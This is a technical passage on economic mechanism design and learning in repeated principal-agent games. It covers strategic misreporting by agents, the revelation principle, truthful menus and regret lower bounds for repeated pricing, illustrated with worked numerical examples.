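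If the principal cannot verify costs, the agent can take the whole surplus by acting as if it could only do nothing or do the most valuable job at a cost equal to the job's full worth to the principal. Suppose that job is worth 10 to the principal and really costs the agent 4. The agent acts as if it cost 10, so the principal pays 10 and gains nothing, and the agent gets the surplus of 6.

The agent has less power if the principal can verify costs, because the agent must then bear any cost it pretends to have, which it can do by wasting effort or avoiding its cheaper methods. Deng and Li prove that the agent can still secure at least $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of the largest possible surplus.

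In a simple case, a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and the agent can choose any probability of success $y$ at no cost. The principal pays only for success, and a principal who knew the agent's true costs could keep almost all of that value. The agent therefore pretends that achieving $y$ costs it $c(y)$, which rises with $y$. To obtain $y$, the principal has to pay $c'(y)$ for a success, which leaves it with $y(1 - c'(y))$ on average.

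Suppose the agent wants the principal to choose $y = 1$ and keep $R$. No smaller $y$ may then leave the principal with more than $R$, so the slope $c'(y)$ must be at least $1 - R/y$. Adding up these slopes from $y = R$, where they become positive, gives the smallest cost that the agent has to bear:

$$\int_R^1 \left(1 - \frac{R}{y}\right) dy = 1 - R + R \ln R.$$

The agent receives $1 - R$ and bears this cost, so it is left with $-R \ln R$. This is largest when $R = 1/e$, where it also equals $1/e$. The agent and the principal each get about 0.37, and the remaining 0.26 is effort that the agent wastes to make its pretended costs real.

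The principal can do much worse than this, and there are cases in which it keeps a vanishing share of the surplus. Its guarantee depends on $L$, the ratio between the largest and smallest expected rewards from the agent's basic actions, leaving out the option of doing nothing. The principal gets at least

$$\frac{1/e - 1/e^2}{1 + \ln L}$$

of the largest possible surplus, which is about 7 per cent when $L$ is 10 and 3 per cent when $L$ is 1,000. Deng and Li also give cases in which the principal gets only $1/(1 + \ln L)$, so no guarantee can shrink more slowly than $1/\log L$. They prove the principal's guarantee for projects that either succeed or fail, and for contracts that pay a fixed share of the reward. The agent's $1/e$ holds more generally.

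### What the agent needs to know

Dogan and colleagues doubt that agents will gain much from pretence in practice, because an agent would need to know the principal's benefits and policy to gain the maximum. But an agent can often gain something with much less knowledge.

In the four-action example, the agent only has to exaggerate how much it likes its true favourite, action 4. If the principal still pays for action 2, the payment rises by the amount of the exaggeration. If the agent exaggerates too much, the principal stops paying and lets it take action 4, which is worth 6 to the agent. An honest agent gets barely more than 6 anyway, because the principal pays only just enough to move it. Apart from the small amount it gives up to mislead the principal at the start, the agent has nothing to lose, even if it knows nothing about $\theta$.

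Pretending is riskier for the agent in the three-action example. Both sides already prefer action 2, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating how much it likes that action. It has to pretend to prefer another action, and it can exaggerate too much. If it acts as if action 3 were worth 11 to it, the principal would have to pay 7 for action 2 and would keep only 1, so the principal prefers to let the agent take action 3 without payment. The agent then gets 3, less than the 4 it would have had by being honest. To avoid this, it needs to know that action 2 is worth about 6 more to the principal than action 3.

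The agent does not need to know much about the algorithm either. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) notes that a follower could reject some offers on purpose, so that the leader thinks they were too low and improves them. This works especially well against the binary search in IPA, because the principal never revises the result. In the experiment by Scheid and colleagues, an agent who imitates a value of 0.43 for action 3 loses less than 0.30 on each false refusal and gains an extra 0.30 on each later purchase. The search for each action lasts only 14 rounds, so 14 later purchases more than make up for the losses from false refusals.

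The agent gains from pretending only if it cares enough about those later purchases. With five actions, the principal starts buying only in round 71, about 40 rounds after the first false refusal. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 0.24 by that refusal, and at that time all the extra payments together are worth less than 0.04 to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth up to about 20. Scheid and colleagues therefore see no problem with myopic agents, including those who deal with the principal only once.

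### Low regret as a defence

Low regret does not protect the principal from an agent that pretends, because ordinary regret, unlike strategic regret, is calculated as if the pretended vector were the agent's true one. A principal that faces the pretended vector (0, 4, 9.5) and keeps 2.5 in every round has no ordinary regret, but its strategic regret is 5.5 a round. If the agent imitates $-\theta$, strategic regret rises to almost 7 a round. A more accurate algorithm only makes the pretence more reliable, since the agent can count on the principal to find the payment the agent wants.

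*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) reverses the roles and shows how a leader can exploit a follower that learns by UCB. The leader first rewards one response until the follower's average payoff from it is high. The leader then switches to a strategy that makes another response better for the follower, but the follower keeps choosing the old one for a time. In games that meet certain conditions, the leader earns more in total this way than it could from any fixed strategy against a follower who knew the payoffs.

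In the three-action example, the principal would do better not to learn. If it committed never to pay, the agent would have no reason to pretend and would take action 2 in every round, leaving the principal with 8. But in the four-action example, the same commitment would bring the principal only 2, compared with almost 6 from paying an honest agent.

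## What the revelation principle yields in the repeated game

A principal that never pays cannot be exploited by an agent that misrepresents its preferences, but it may give up most of what it could earn from an honest agent. It could do better with a mechanism that pays for actions and still makes truthful behaviour the agent's best response. The revelation principle guarantees that such a mechanism exists, but not that the principal earns more from it than by never paying.

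### The principle and its proof

According to the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of some incentive-compatible direct mechanism. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, traces the idea to Allan Gibbard's 1973 work and names several economists, including himself, who then found the general principle independently. His 1982 version also covers hidden actions. In it, a trusted mediator collects everyone's reports and recommends an action to each agent, and the agents must find it best to report honestly and follow the recommendations.

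The proof works by simulating the original mechanism. In the earlier example, low-cost patients gained 4 dollars each by telling the provider that their daily cost was 2 dollars. Suppose the provider now gives patients who answer "1 dollar" the contract they used to get by lying, which pays 8 dollars for four days. Both answers lead to the same contract, so nobody gains by lying. But the provider still buys four days from everyone, and low-cost patients still gain 4 dollars each.

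In general, suppose that an agent with utility vector $s$ does best under some mechanism by following the strategy $\sigma(s)$, and let $U(\sigma, s)$ be what it gets from a strategy $\sigma$. Because $\sigma(s)$ is its best strategy,

$$U(\sigma(s), s) \ge U(\sigma(\hat{s}), s) \quad \text{for every other vector } \hat{s}.$$

In the new mechanism, the agent reports its vector and the mechanism carries out the matching strategy on its behalf. The left side of the inequality is what the agent gets by reporting $s$, and the right side is what it gets by reporting $\hat{s}$, so the truth is a best response. With several agents, the same argument applies to each one if the others report truthfully. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself", because an agent who gained by lying in the new mechanism would already have gained by changing its strategy in the original one.

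### A truthful version of a learning algorithm

The strategy $\sigma(s)$ may extend over many rounds, so the argument also applies to a principal who learns. Before the first round, the principal asks the agent for its utility vector and works out how an agent with that vector would have misled the learning algorithm. It then runs the algorithm against that manipulation. In each round it tells the agent which action to take and pays what the algorithm would have paid. The agent obeys because it would have chosen the same actions itself.

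In the three-action example, the agent truthfully reports $s = (0, 4, 3)$. The principal therefore knows $s$ from the start, but it has promised to pay as if it did not. It works out that this agent would have imitated a vector close to $-\theta$, goes through the early rounds, including the false refusals, and then pays almost 7 for action 2 in every remaining round. The agent gets almost 11 and the principal keeps barely more than 1, exactly as if the agent had deceived the algorithm.

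Truthfulness alone therefore recovers none of the information rent. The principle is still useful because every learning algorithm has a truthful counterpart with the same payoffs, so no algorithm can earn more from a strategic agent than the best truthful direct mechanism does. A principal who wants to know the limits of learning can study truthful mechanisms, which are much simpler than learning algorithms. For a seller who repeatedly sets prices for a patient buyer, the problem reduces to a single round.

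Forges (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, explains that Myerson's 1982 result implies that no communication process can do better for the principal than the best incentive-compatible direct mechanism. Finding that mechanism is often a routine calculation. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*, revisit Myerson's method of finding it by linear programming.

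In the mechanism, the agent has to report all private information that affects its strategy. For example, misleading IPA would have been worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 but not for one with a discount factor of 0.9. If the principal does not know the discount factor, as in *Learning to Lead*, the agent has to report that too.

### Reports over many rounds

The principal needs only one report if the agent's preferences never change, but needs a new report in each round if the agent learns something new in each round. In *Learning to Lead*, the agent's type is random in every round, so the principal asks for a new report each time.

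Sugaya and Wolitzky study such mechanisms in general in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (2021). In every period, each player reports its last action and what it has just observed, and a mediator recommends its next action. Françoise Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle holds here for Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best given the plans of the others. In her argument, each player has a personal mediator who handles all its communication with the original mechanism. A player has no reason to lie to a mediator who works only for it. The new mechanism then does the work of all the personal mediators.

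Nash equilibrium is a weak requirement when a game has several stages, because it allows empty threats. A player can threaten a punishment it would not want to carry out, as long as the threat works and the player never has to act on it. Sequential equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring players to act rationally even in situations that should never arise, with beliefs that small mistakes by the players could explain. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the revelation principle can fail under this stricter requirement.

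In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and the mediator later chooses A or B. Player 1 gains 1 if the two choices differ but loses 3 by choosing C, so it never wants to choose C. The mediator recommends A or B at random and then makes the same choice. To stop player 1 from switching, the mediator needs player 2 to punish any mismatch. But punishing lowers player 2's payoff unless player 1 chose C and a coin that only player 1 saw came up a particular way. Player 2 will therefore punish only if it is certain that both happened.

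Under a truthful direct mechanism, player 2 cannot be certain that punishment is justified. If player 1 chose C by mistake, it would report whatever made punishment least likely, so player 2 would think the punishment justified with probability at most one half. The mediator can solve this problem with one extra message, a promise to ignore player 1's later reports. Player 1 has no reason to lie after receiving this promise. If the mediator then tells player 2 to punish, player 2 can believe that the mediator made the promise by mistake, that player 1 chose C and reported it honestly, and that the mediator then broke its promise by mistake. A direct mechanism cannot include the extra message, even though the mediator never sends it when everyone follows the plan.

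The principle is still useful for calculation. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that an outcome is possible in sequential equilibrium under some communication system exactly when it is possible in an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium in which players never take an action that no reasonable belief could justify. Myerson proved a similar result in 1986 for a different kind of equilibrium.

The failure does not affect a principal with one agent. The principal is bound by its commitment, so there is no second player whose threats must be believable. The agent meets an unexpected situation only after departing from its own plan, and making that part of the plan rational changes nobody else's incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that with one agent, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also possible in a sequential equilibrium with honest reports. The same holds for any number of agents if they only report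 and take no actions. These theorems cover games with finitely many periods, types and actions. For one agent, the simulation argument also works without these limits, provided the agent has a best strategy.

An agent who also takes hidden actions can make a false report and then choose the action that best suits it. A mechanism that deters lying alone and disobedience alone may still fail to deter the two together. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a multistage revelation principle that accounts for such combinations. The principle also allows for agents who cannot make every false report, such as one who can hide a skill but cannot claim a skill it lacks.

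### Menus in place of reports

With one agent and one round, a truthful direct mechanism assigns an action and a payment to every utility vector that the agent might report. If two reports lead to the same action, they must carry the same payment, because otherwise the agent would always make the better-paid report. The mechanism therefore comes down to one payment for each action. The principal can post these payments as a menu and let the agent choose, without asking it anything. (If the mechanism picks actions at random, the items on the menu are lotteries.)

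Conversely, every fixed menu of payments is incentive compatible, because the agent picks the action that is best under its true utility whatever payments the principal posts. In the model of Dogan and colleagues, each round's offer is such a menu, so the agent misleads the principal only to improve later offers.

A learning algorithm also offers the agent a menu, in which each item is a way of playing all $T$ rounds together with the sequence of payments it leads to. The agent picks the item it likes best. A patient agent who refuses a few good offers to raise later payments is choosing an item that the designer did not intend to include.

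### Which rules can be made truthful

The principal can start from a rule that specifies the action it wants from each type of agent, but only some of these rules have payments that make truthful reporting a best response.

The condition is simplest when a single number describes the agent's preferences. Suppose that each day of treatment costs the patient $c$, and that a patient who reports $c$ gets $q(c)$ days of treatment and a payment of $p(c)$. An honest patient gains $U(c) = p(c) - c\,q(c)$. The same patient could report $c'$ instead, so incentive compatibility requires

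$$U(c) \ge p(c') - c\,q(c') = U(c') + (c' - c)\,q(c').$$

A patient with cost $c'$ must not gain by reporting $c$ either. If $c$ is the lower cost, the two conditions together give

$$(c' - c)\,q(c') \le U(c) - U(c') \le (c' - c)\,q(c).$$

It follows that $q(c) \ge q(c')$, so patients with lower costs must get at least as many days of treatment. As $c'$ approaches $c$, both bounds show that the patient's gain falls at the rate $q(c)$ as its cost rises. Adding up these changes from $c$ to the highest possible cost $\bar{c}$ gives the envelope formula for the payment:

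$$p(c) = c\,q(c) + U(\bar{c}) + \int_c^{\bar{c}} q(z)\,dz.$$

The first term covers the patient's cost, and the other two make up the patient's information rent. Once the provider has decided how many days to buy from each kind of patient, it has only $U(\bar{c})$ left to choose, which it will normally set to zero.

The provider's repaired menu offers 8 dollars for four days and 11 dollars for seven. Patients take seven days if their daily cost is below 1 dollar, four days if it is between 1 and 2 dollars, and none if it is higher. For a patient with a daily cost of 1 dollar, the integral is 4 days times the 1-dollar range from 1 to 2, so the rent is 4 dollars. Adding the patient's 7-dollar cost for seven days gives the payment of 11 dollars.

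A utility vector has several entries that can vary independently, so "lower cost" no longer puts agents in order. The condition that replaces monotonicity is cyclic monotonicity. Take any list of utility vectors $s^1, \dots, s^k$, let $a_i$ be the action that the rule assigns to $s^i$, and let $a_{k+1}$ be $a_1$. The rule is cyclically monotone if, for every such list,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s^i_{a_i} \ge \sum_{i=1}^{k} s^i_{a_{i+1}}.$$

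Under cyclic monotonicity, if the agents stood in a circle and each took the next one's action, their total utility could not rise. Every truthful mechanism meets this condition, because each agent must prefer its own action and payment to its neighbour's, and the payments cancel when these preferences are added together. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) cites a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet that this is the condition for suitable payments to exist.

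For example, a principal cannot get action 4 from an agent with vector (0, 4, 3, 6) and action 2 from an agent with vector (0, 4, 3, 7.8). Their utilities from these actions add up to 10, but would add up to 11.8 if they swapped actions. Both agents value action 2 equally, but the second values action 4 more than the first does, so any payments that lead the second to choose action 2 over action 4 would lead the first to do the same.

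Doval and Smolin also cite David Rahman's interpretation of cyclic monotonicity for an agent whose type changes from round to round. A principal who knows how often each type occurs could punish an agent who reports some type too often. The agent can avoid punishment by exchanging reports among its types so that each type is still reported as often as it occurs. Cyclic monotonicity means that no such exchange benefits the agent.

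One rule that always passes is to choose the action with the largest combined value $s_a + \theta_a$. When the agents pass their actions around the circle, the principal's total benefit stays the same because the same actions are taken. If the agents' total utility rose, the total combined value would rise too, which is impossible because each agent already had the action with the largest combined value. The payments that support this rule are $\theta_a$, the principal's benefit from the action, minus a constant. With these payments, the agent chooses the action that is best for the two of them together.

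### A menu for the two examples

The principal in these examples cannot charge the agent, so it has to replace negative payments with zero. Suppose it posts the payment

$$\pi_a = \max(\theta_a - F,\, 0)$$

for every action and never changes it. It then keeps exactly $F$ from any action it pays for.

With $F = 5$, the payments in the three-action example are (0, 3, 0). The agent's totals are 0, 7 and 3, so it takes action 2 and the principal keeps 8 − 3 = 5. In the four-action example, where the agent's utilities are (0, 4, 3, 6) and the principal's benefits are (1, 8, 7, 2), the payments are (0, 3, 2, 0). The agent's totals are 0, 7, 5 and 6, so it again takes action 2 and the principal keeps 5. The menu stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses truthfully whether its discount factor is 0 or 0.99.

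If the principal raises $F$ to 7 in the four-action example, it pays only 1 for action 2. The agent would get 5 from action 2 and 6 from action 4, so it takes action 4 without payment and the principal keeps 2.

| What the principal does | Principal keeps, three actions | Principal keeps, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays | 8 | 2 |
| Learns from a truthful agent | 8 | almost 6 |
| Learns from an agent that imitates a vector close to $-\theta$ | just over 1 | just over 1 |
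| Posts the menu with $F = 5$ | 5 | 5 |
| Posts the menu with $F = 7$ | 7 | 2 |

$F$ behaves like a price. The agent can either pay $F$ to receive the principal's full benefit from its action, or decline and take its own favourite without payment. It accepts if

$$F < \max_a (s_a + \theta_a) - \max_a s_a.$$

The right side is the most the agent would pay, which is 8 in the three-action example and 6 in the four-action example. A higher price $F$ earns the principal more if the agent accepts but raises the risk that the agent declines. If the agent declines, the principal receives its benefit from the agent's favourite action, which is 8 in the three-action example and 2 in the four-action example.

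To set $F$ well, the principal needs some idea of what the agent would pay. Suppose that in the four-action example it knows everything except the agent's utility from action 4, which is equally likely to be anything between 4 and 12. The most the agent would pay for the deal is then about equally likely to be anything between 0 and 8, apart from a small correction that does not matter for prices above 2. At such a price, the agent accepts with probability $(8 - F)/8$, and the principal keeps on average

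$$2 + (F - 2)\,\frac{8 - F}{8}.$$

This is largest at $F = 5$, where it is about 3.1. The principal would keep only 2 if it never paid.

A menu of this form is not always the best one. The weekly treatment is worth 12 dollars to the provider for four days and 17 for seven, so with $F = 4$ the provider would pay 8 and 13 dollars and keep 4 dollars from every patient. With $F$ just under 10, it would keep almost 10 dollars from each low-cost patient and lose the high-cost ones. If two patients in five have the low cost, the provider averages about 4 dollars per patient either way. With the earlier menu of 8 dollars for four days and about 11 for seven, it earns 4 dollars from each high-cost patient and about 6 from each low-cost one, an average of about 4.80. The average is higher because the provider pays low-cost patients only about 3 dollars for the three extra days, which are worth 5 dollars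 to it.

When the principal posts these payments, the agent learns a lot about what its actions are worth to the principal. Doval and Smolin examine whether a principal could profit by hiding such information. In their example, a seller knows whether demand is high or low, and a buyer values the good at either 0.5 or 1, with the higher value more likely when demand is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high, without telling the buyer beforehand which price applies. Each kind of buyer pays, on average, exactly what the good is worth to it, so in a single sale the seller takes the whole surplus. If the seller repeats this mechanism, the buyer learns from its first purchase whether demand is high, and if it is, never buys again.

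Doval and Smolin prove that when an infinitely patient agent uses one fixed mechanism repeatedly, the principal can do no better than reveal what it knows, as long as that information does not affect the agent's utility from each outcome. They also consider mechanisms that respond to the agent's past reports when the agent's type changes randomly each round. If payments can transfer utility between the principal and the agent, these mechanisms do not allow any allocations beyond those possible with a fixed mechanism.

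### What the principle takes for granted

The simulation argument requires commitment, because an agent that truthfully reports (0, 4, 3) reveals to the principal that it would take action 2 without payment.

A fixed menu is incentive compatible whatever the distribution of preferences, but the principal needs a prior, such as the range from 4 to 12 above, to choose the best menu. With several agents, a direct mechanism that is truthful under one distribution may not be truthful under another, because each agent decides what to report by considering what the others are likely to report. The revelation gap is the loss from using only mechanisms that are truthful under every distribution the principal thinks possible. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, credits Feng and Hartline with introducing the term, and Feng, Hartline and Li with showing that the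 gap exists for revenue.

One of Whitmeyer's examples shows how the gap arises. The principal and agent 1 both want the outcome, 0 or 1, to match agent 2's type. Agent 2 prefers outcome 0 whatever its type, so its reports are useless. Both agents know which type is more likely, but the principal does not. The principal does best by letting agent 1 choose the outcome. In a direct mechanism, agent 1 reports only its own type, and since it has only one possible type, the principal learns nothing. If the agents could report the distribution of types as well as their own types, a truthful mechanism would do as well as letting agent 1 choose.

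With a single agent, the gap usually disappears. The agent's best strategy depends on its own utility and the principal's rule, but not on how common its preferences are, so the simulation reproduces every outcome under all distributions at once. An exception is when the principal has data the agent has not seen, because the agent's guess about that data depends on the distribution. Feng, Hartline and Li study such a case, in which a seller faces one buyer and has seen a single valuation drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's.

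The revelation principle also assumes that agents can report their private information without effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives examples in which the principle fails because computation lowers the players' utility. In one of them, the players send a mediator only the first few digits of their private information and then follow its advice. Reporting can also be difficult for a single agent. For example, a patient may find it hard to put a dollar value on each level of treatment but easy to choose between two offers. Choosing from a short menu takes less effort than reporting to a direct mechanism, but choosing from a menu of plans for 2,100 weeks would not.

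Finally, the principle guarantees only that truthful reporting is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, which may have others. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, two agents each want to be truthful if the other is truthful and to lie if the other lies. The principal gets a high payoff if both are truthful and a low one if both lie. It can remove the equilibrium in which both lie by giving each agent a third message that pays more than lying. Once neither agent lies, the truth is better than the third message, so both tell the truth. No direct mechanism can do this, because it has only one message per type.

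A principal who worries about the bad equilibrium would prefer the mechanism with the extra message. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the principal judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. If the principal doesn't know the prior, the principle also requires it to judge each mechanism by the most favourable prior, and can still fail when several agents have private information.

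Payments remove most of the difficulty. Whitmeyer shows that if the principal can set them freely and the agents' types are independent, a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful can bring the principal arbitrarily close to the payoff of any equilibrium. The method adds side bets between the agents on each other's reports. Each bet is fair if the other agent is truthful, so truth remains a best response. If false reports make some answer more or less common than it should be, the other agent can profit from the bet. When the bets are large enough, no equilibrium involves lying. The earlier *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, by Palfrey and Srivastava, removes unwanted equilibria by assuming instead that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This result also assumes that each agent's utility depends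 only on its own information.

A single agent has nobody to coordinate with, so it can have several equilibrium strategies only if it is indifferent between them. If it strictly prefers to tell the truth, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium and the side bets are unnecessary. The provider created this strict preference by paying low-cost patients an extra cent for seven days. In the four-action example, the agent is indifferent at $F = 6$, and the principal can remove the indifference by setting $F$ at 5.99.

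## Why learning earns nothing from a patient agent with fixed preferences

If the agent's preferences never change and it cares about later rounds as much as the present one, the principal cannot do better by learning from the agent's choices than by offering a fixed menu. The simplest case is a seller who offers the same good to one buyer in each of $T$ rounds. The buyer always values the good at $v$, a number between 0 and 1 that only the buyer knows. In each round the seller posts a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses.

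Amin and colleagues were motivated by the sale of advertising space. A publisher may sell thousands of spaces a day by automated auction, and many of these auctions attract only one bidder, so the publisher's revenue depends on the minimum price it sets. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its pricing algorithm before the first round and that the buyer responds in the way that is best for her.

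### A buyer who refuses on purpose

Suppose the good is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and the seller uses the bandit algorithm UCB to choose among the prices 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A truthful buyer would pay 0.8 in nearly every round. If she accepts only 0.1, UCB tries the higher prices in a number of rounds that grows only like $\log T$ and charges 0.1 in the rest. In a long game, the seller's strategic regret is about 0.7 a round, although its ordinary regret is small.

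Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that advertisers in search auctions behaved strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue.

A more cautious algorithm might resist this particular buyer. But Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

### Averaging many rounds into one

Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight the buyer gives to round $t$. The weights start at 1 and never rise, and their sum $T_\gamma$ is the buyer's discounted horizon. By the theorem, for every pricing algorithm there is some value $v$ at which the seller's strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$.

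The proof turns the whole interaction into a mechanism for a single round. Take a buyer with value $b$ who plays as well as she can against the algorithm. Let $a_t(b)$ be 1 if she buys in round $t$ and 0 if she doesn't, and let $p_t(b)$ be the price she faces. The weighted averages of her purchases and payments are

$$q(b) = \frac{1}{T_\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t\, a_t(b), \qquad r(b) = \frac{1}{T_\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t\, a_t(b)\, p_t(b).$$

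In the one-round mechanism, the buyer reports a value $b$, receives the good with probability $q(b)$ and pays $r(b)$ on average. If the algorithm sets prices at random, $q(b)$ and $r(b)$ also average over that randomness.

This mechanism is incentive compatible. A buyer with value $v$ who reports $b$ gets $v\,q(b) - r(b)$, which is $1/T_\gamma$ times what she would have got in the long game by choosing as a buyer with value $b$ does. She could have made those choices, and they would have been no better for her than her own, so she gains nothing by a false report. This is the simulation argument again, applied to averages. She also never loses by taking part, because she could have refused every price in the long game.

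Any such mechanism loses $v - r(v)$ on a buyer with value $v$. To show that this loss is large for some buyer, consider two buyers, with values 1/4 and 1/2, and let $r$ be the first buyer's average payment.

1. The first buyer pays no more than the good is worth to her on average, so she receives it with probability at least $4r$.
2. The second buyer could report 1/4. She would then gain at least $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4r - r = r$.
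3. She must therefore gain at least $r$ when she is truthful, and the seller loses at least that much on her.
4. The seller loses $1/4 - r$ on the first buyer. The two losses add up to at least 1/4, so one of them is at least 1/8.

Amin and colleagues use the same two buyers but divide the cases less evenly, and get 1/12. Either way, the loss comes from the same trade-off between sales and information rent that the health provider faced.

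The last step goes back to the long game, in which the buyer discounts later rounds but the seller counts all of them fully. The seller's strategic regret exceeds $T_\gamma$ times the one-round loss by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\gamma_t)\,\bigl(v - a_t(v)\,p_t(v)\bigr).$$

This sum is not negative if the buyer never pays more than $v$. But she might pay more if, for example, the seller promised her free goods for the rest of the game. Because she can stop buying at any time, she accepts such a loss only if her later gains outweigh it even after discounting. Later rounds have larger weights $1-\gamma_t$ in this sum, so the gains outweigh the loss here too. The sum is therefore never negative, and the one-round bound also holds in the long game.

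A buyer who does not discount has $T_\gamma = T$, so the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With the constant 1/8, the seller loses at least 1,250 over 10,000 rounds for some value of the good. If the buyer has a discount factor of 0.99, her horizon is 100 rounds and the lower bound on the loss falls to 12.5.

Zuo (2026) proves in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* that the seller's regret must still grow at least in proportion to $T_\gamma$ even if the seller makes richer offers by posting a menu of delivery probabilities, each with its own price.

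### When the seller knows how likely each value is

The lower bound concerns the buyer's value that is worst for the seller. A seller who knows from experience how common each value is may care instead about average revenue. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who fixes a price $p$ then sells with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ a round on average. This is largest at $p = 1/2$, where the seller earns 1/4 a round out of an average surplus of 1/2.

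Against a truthful buyer, the seller can improve on the fixed price by learning. In a two-round game without discounting, it could start at 1/2. If the buyer accepts, her value is at least 1/2 and the best second price is 1/2 again. If she refuses, her value is below 1/2 and the best second price is 1/4. The seller earns 9/16 over the two rounds, compared with 1/2 from the fixed price.

A patient buyer knows that refusing will bring the price down. She gains $2v - 1$ by buying twice at 1/2 and $v - 1/4$ by waiting for the lower price, so she accepts the first offer only if her value is at least 3/4. The seller earns a total of 1 from each buyer above 3/4, who make up a quarter of buyers, and 1/4 from each buyer between 1/4 and 3/4, who make up half. Its average revenue per buyer is 3/8, less than it would earn by keeping the price at 1/2.

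In this example, buyers get no goods if their value is below 1/4, one good if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and two if it is above 3/4. The seller would sell the same quantities on average by tossing a coin before the first round to choose a price of 1/4 or 3/4 for both rounds. At either price, the seller earns 3/16 a round, or 3/8 over two rounds.

No learning algorithm can earn more on average from a patient buyer with a fixed value than the best fixed price. In the averaged mechanism, $q(v)$ cannot fall as $v$ rises, so a random price that is at most $v$ with probability $q(v)$ sells each buyer the same amount as the algorithm does. By the envelope formula, the payments are also the same, apart from anything the seller gives away to a buyer with value 0. The algorithm can therefore earn no more than this random price, which earns no more on average than the best fixed price. *Optimal Pricing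 in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) proves this result for any continuous distribution of values with a finite mean, as long as the seller and the buyer discount equally.

They also show that schemes other than the fixed price can be optimal. Over ten rounds without discounting, the seller could ask 5 for the first good, give the other nine away to a buyer who accepts, and charge more than 1 for each if she refuses. Buyers with values above 1/2 accept, and the seller earns 2.5 on average, as it would from ten offers at 1/2.

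### When the seller has no prior

A seller who knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1 cannot calculate an average, but it can limit its largest possible loss. If it charges a fixed price $p$, it loses almost $p$ when the value is just below $p$, and $1-p$ when the value is 1. The fixed price that minimizes the largest loss is therefore 1/2, at which the seller can lose up to 1/2 per round.

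It can do better by choosing the price at random, as Bergemann and Schlag (2008) showed in *Pricing without Priors*. The best distribution has density $1/p$ between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1. A buyer whose value $v$ is above $1/e$ then pays on average

$$\int_{1/e}^{v} p \cdot \frac{1}{p}\, dp = v - \frac{1}{e},$$

so the seller loses exactly $1/e$ on her. Buyers with lower values never buy, but the seller loses less than $1/e$ on them because the good is worth less than that to them.

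In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) gives a short proof that no other mechanism has a smaller maximum loss. Rescaled to values of at most 1, the proof assumes that the buyer's value is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e$ and 1. Every price in that range then earns $1/e$ on average, and no mechanism earns more. The average value is $2/e$, so the seller loses at least $1/e$ on average, and therefore at least $1/e$ on some buyer. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) confirms the $1/e$ figure for ranges of values that start at 0.

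Together with the averaging argument, this raises the constant in the lower bound of Amin and colleagues from 1/12 to $1/e$. Without discounting, the smallest strategic regret that a seller can guarantee is exactly $T/e$, or about 3,679 over 10,000 rounds. The seller can achieve this by drawing a new price from the same distribution in every round and ignoring the buyer's answers.

The best rule without a prior differs from the best rule for a known distribution. The table assumes a buyer who does not discount.

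| What the seller does | Average revenue per round, uniform values | Largest loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Starts at 1/2, then repeats it or drops to 1/4 (two rounds) | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Draws prices with density $1/p$ | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Hartline prefers to judge a seller by the share of the buyer's value it collects, since a loss of 0.37 matters far more for a good worth a dollar than for one worth millions. By this standard the random price above guarantees nothing, because it collects nothing from buyers with low values. If values lie between 1 and $h$, a different random price guarantees a share of $1/(1+\ln h)$, about 30 per cent when $h$ is 10. Learning cannot raise this guarantee when nobody discounts, because the averaging used in the earlier argument also leaves shares unchanged.

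### Long contracts that repeat short ones

Economists had found a similar result for regulated firms almost thirty years before Amin and colleagues. In *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, Baron and Besanko (1984) study a regulator who sets a firm's prices over many periods and can commit to a policy for all of them. Only the firm knows its costs, which may change. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, summarise the result for a firm whose costs stay the same, which is that the best long contract repeats the best one-period contract. In their own two-period model, a regulator that can commit does best by offering the same scheme twice and promising not to use what it learns in the first period.

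If the principal and agent use the same weights for the periods, both payoffs again depend only on the weighted averages of what happens. The value of a long contract to each side is then the value of a one-period contract with those averages, multiplied by the sum of the weights. Zuo notes that economists call this "false dynamics", a term he takes from a textbook by Tilman Börgers.

If two in five patients have the low cost, the provider who pays for weekly treatment earns about 4.80 dollars per patient from the best one-week menu. The result implies that over a year with patients who do not discount, the provider cannot average more than that per week, whatever it infers from their choices.

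The comparison needs more care with many actions and a complicated utility vector, because in a long game the principal can make an agent take an unattractive action today by threatening to withdraw later offers, which is impossible in a single round. The averaging argument therefore compares the long contract with a one-round mechanism that draws an action and can hold the agent to it. Zuo cites 2025 work by Albert and colleagues on which games let a principal profit from repetition even when both sides share a discount factor.

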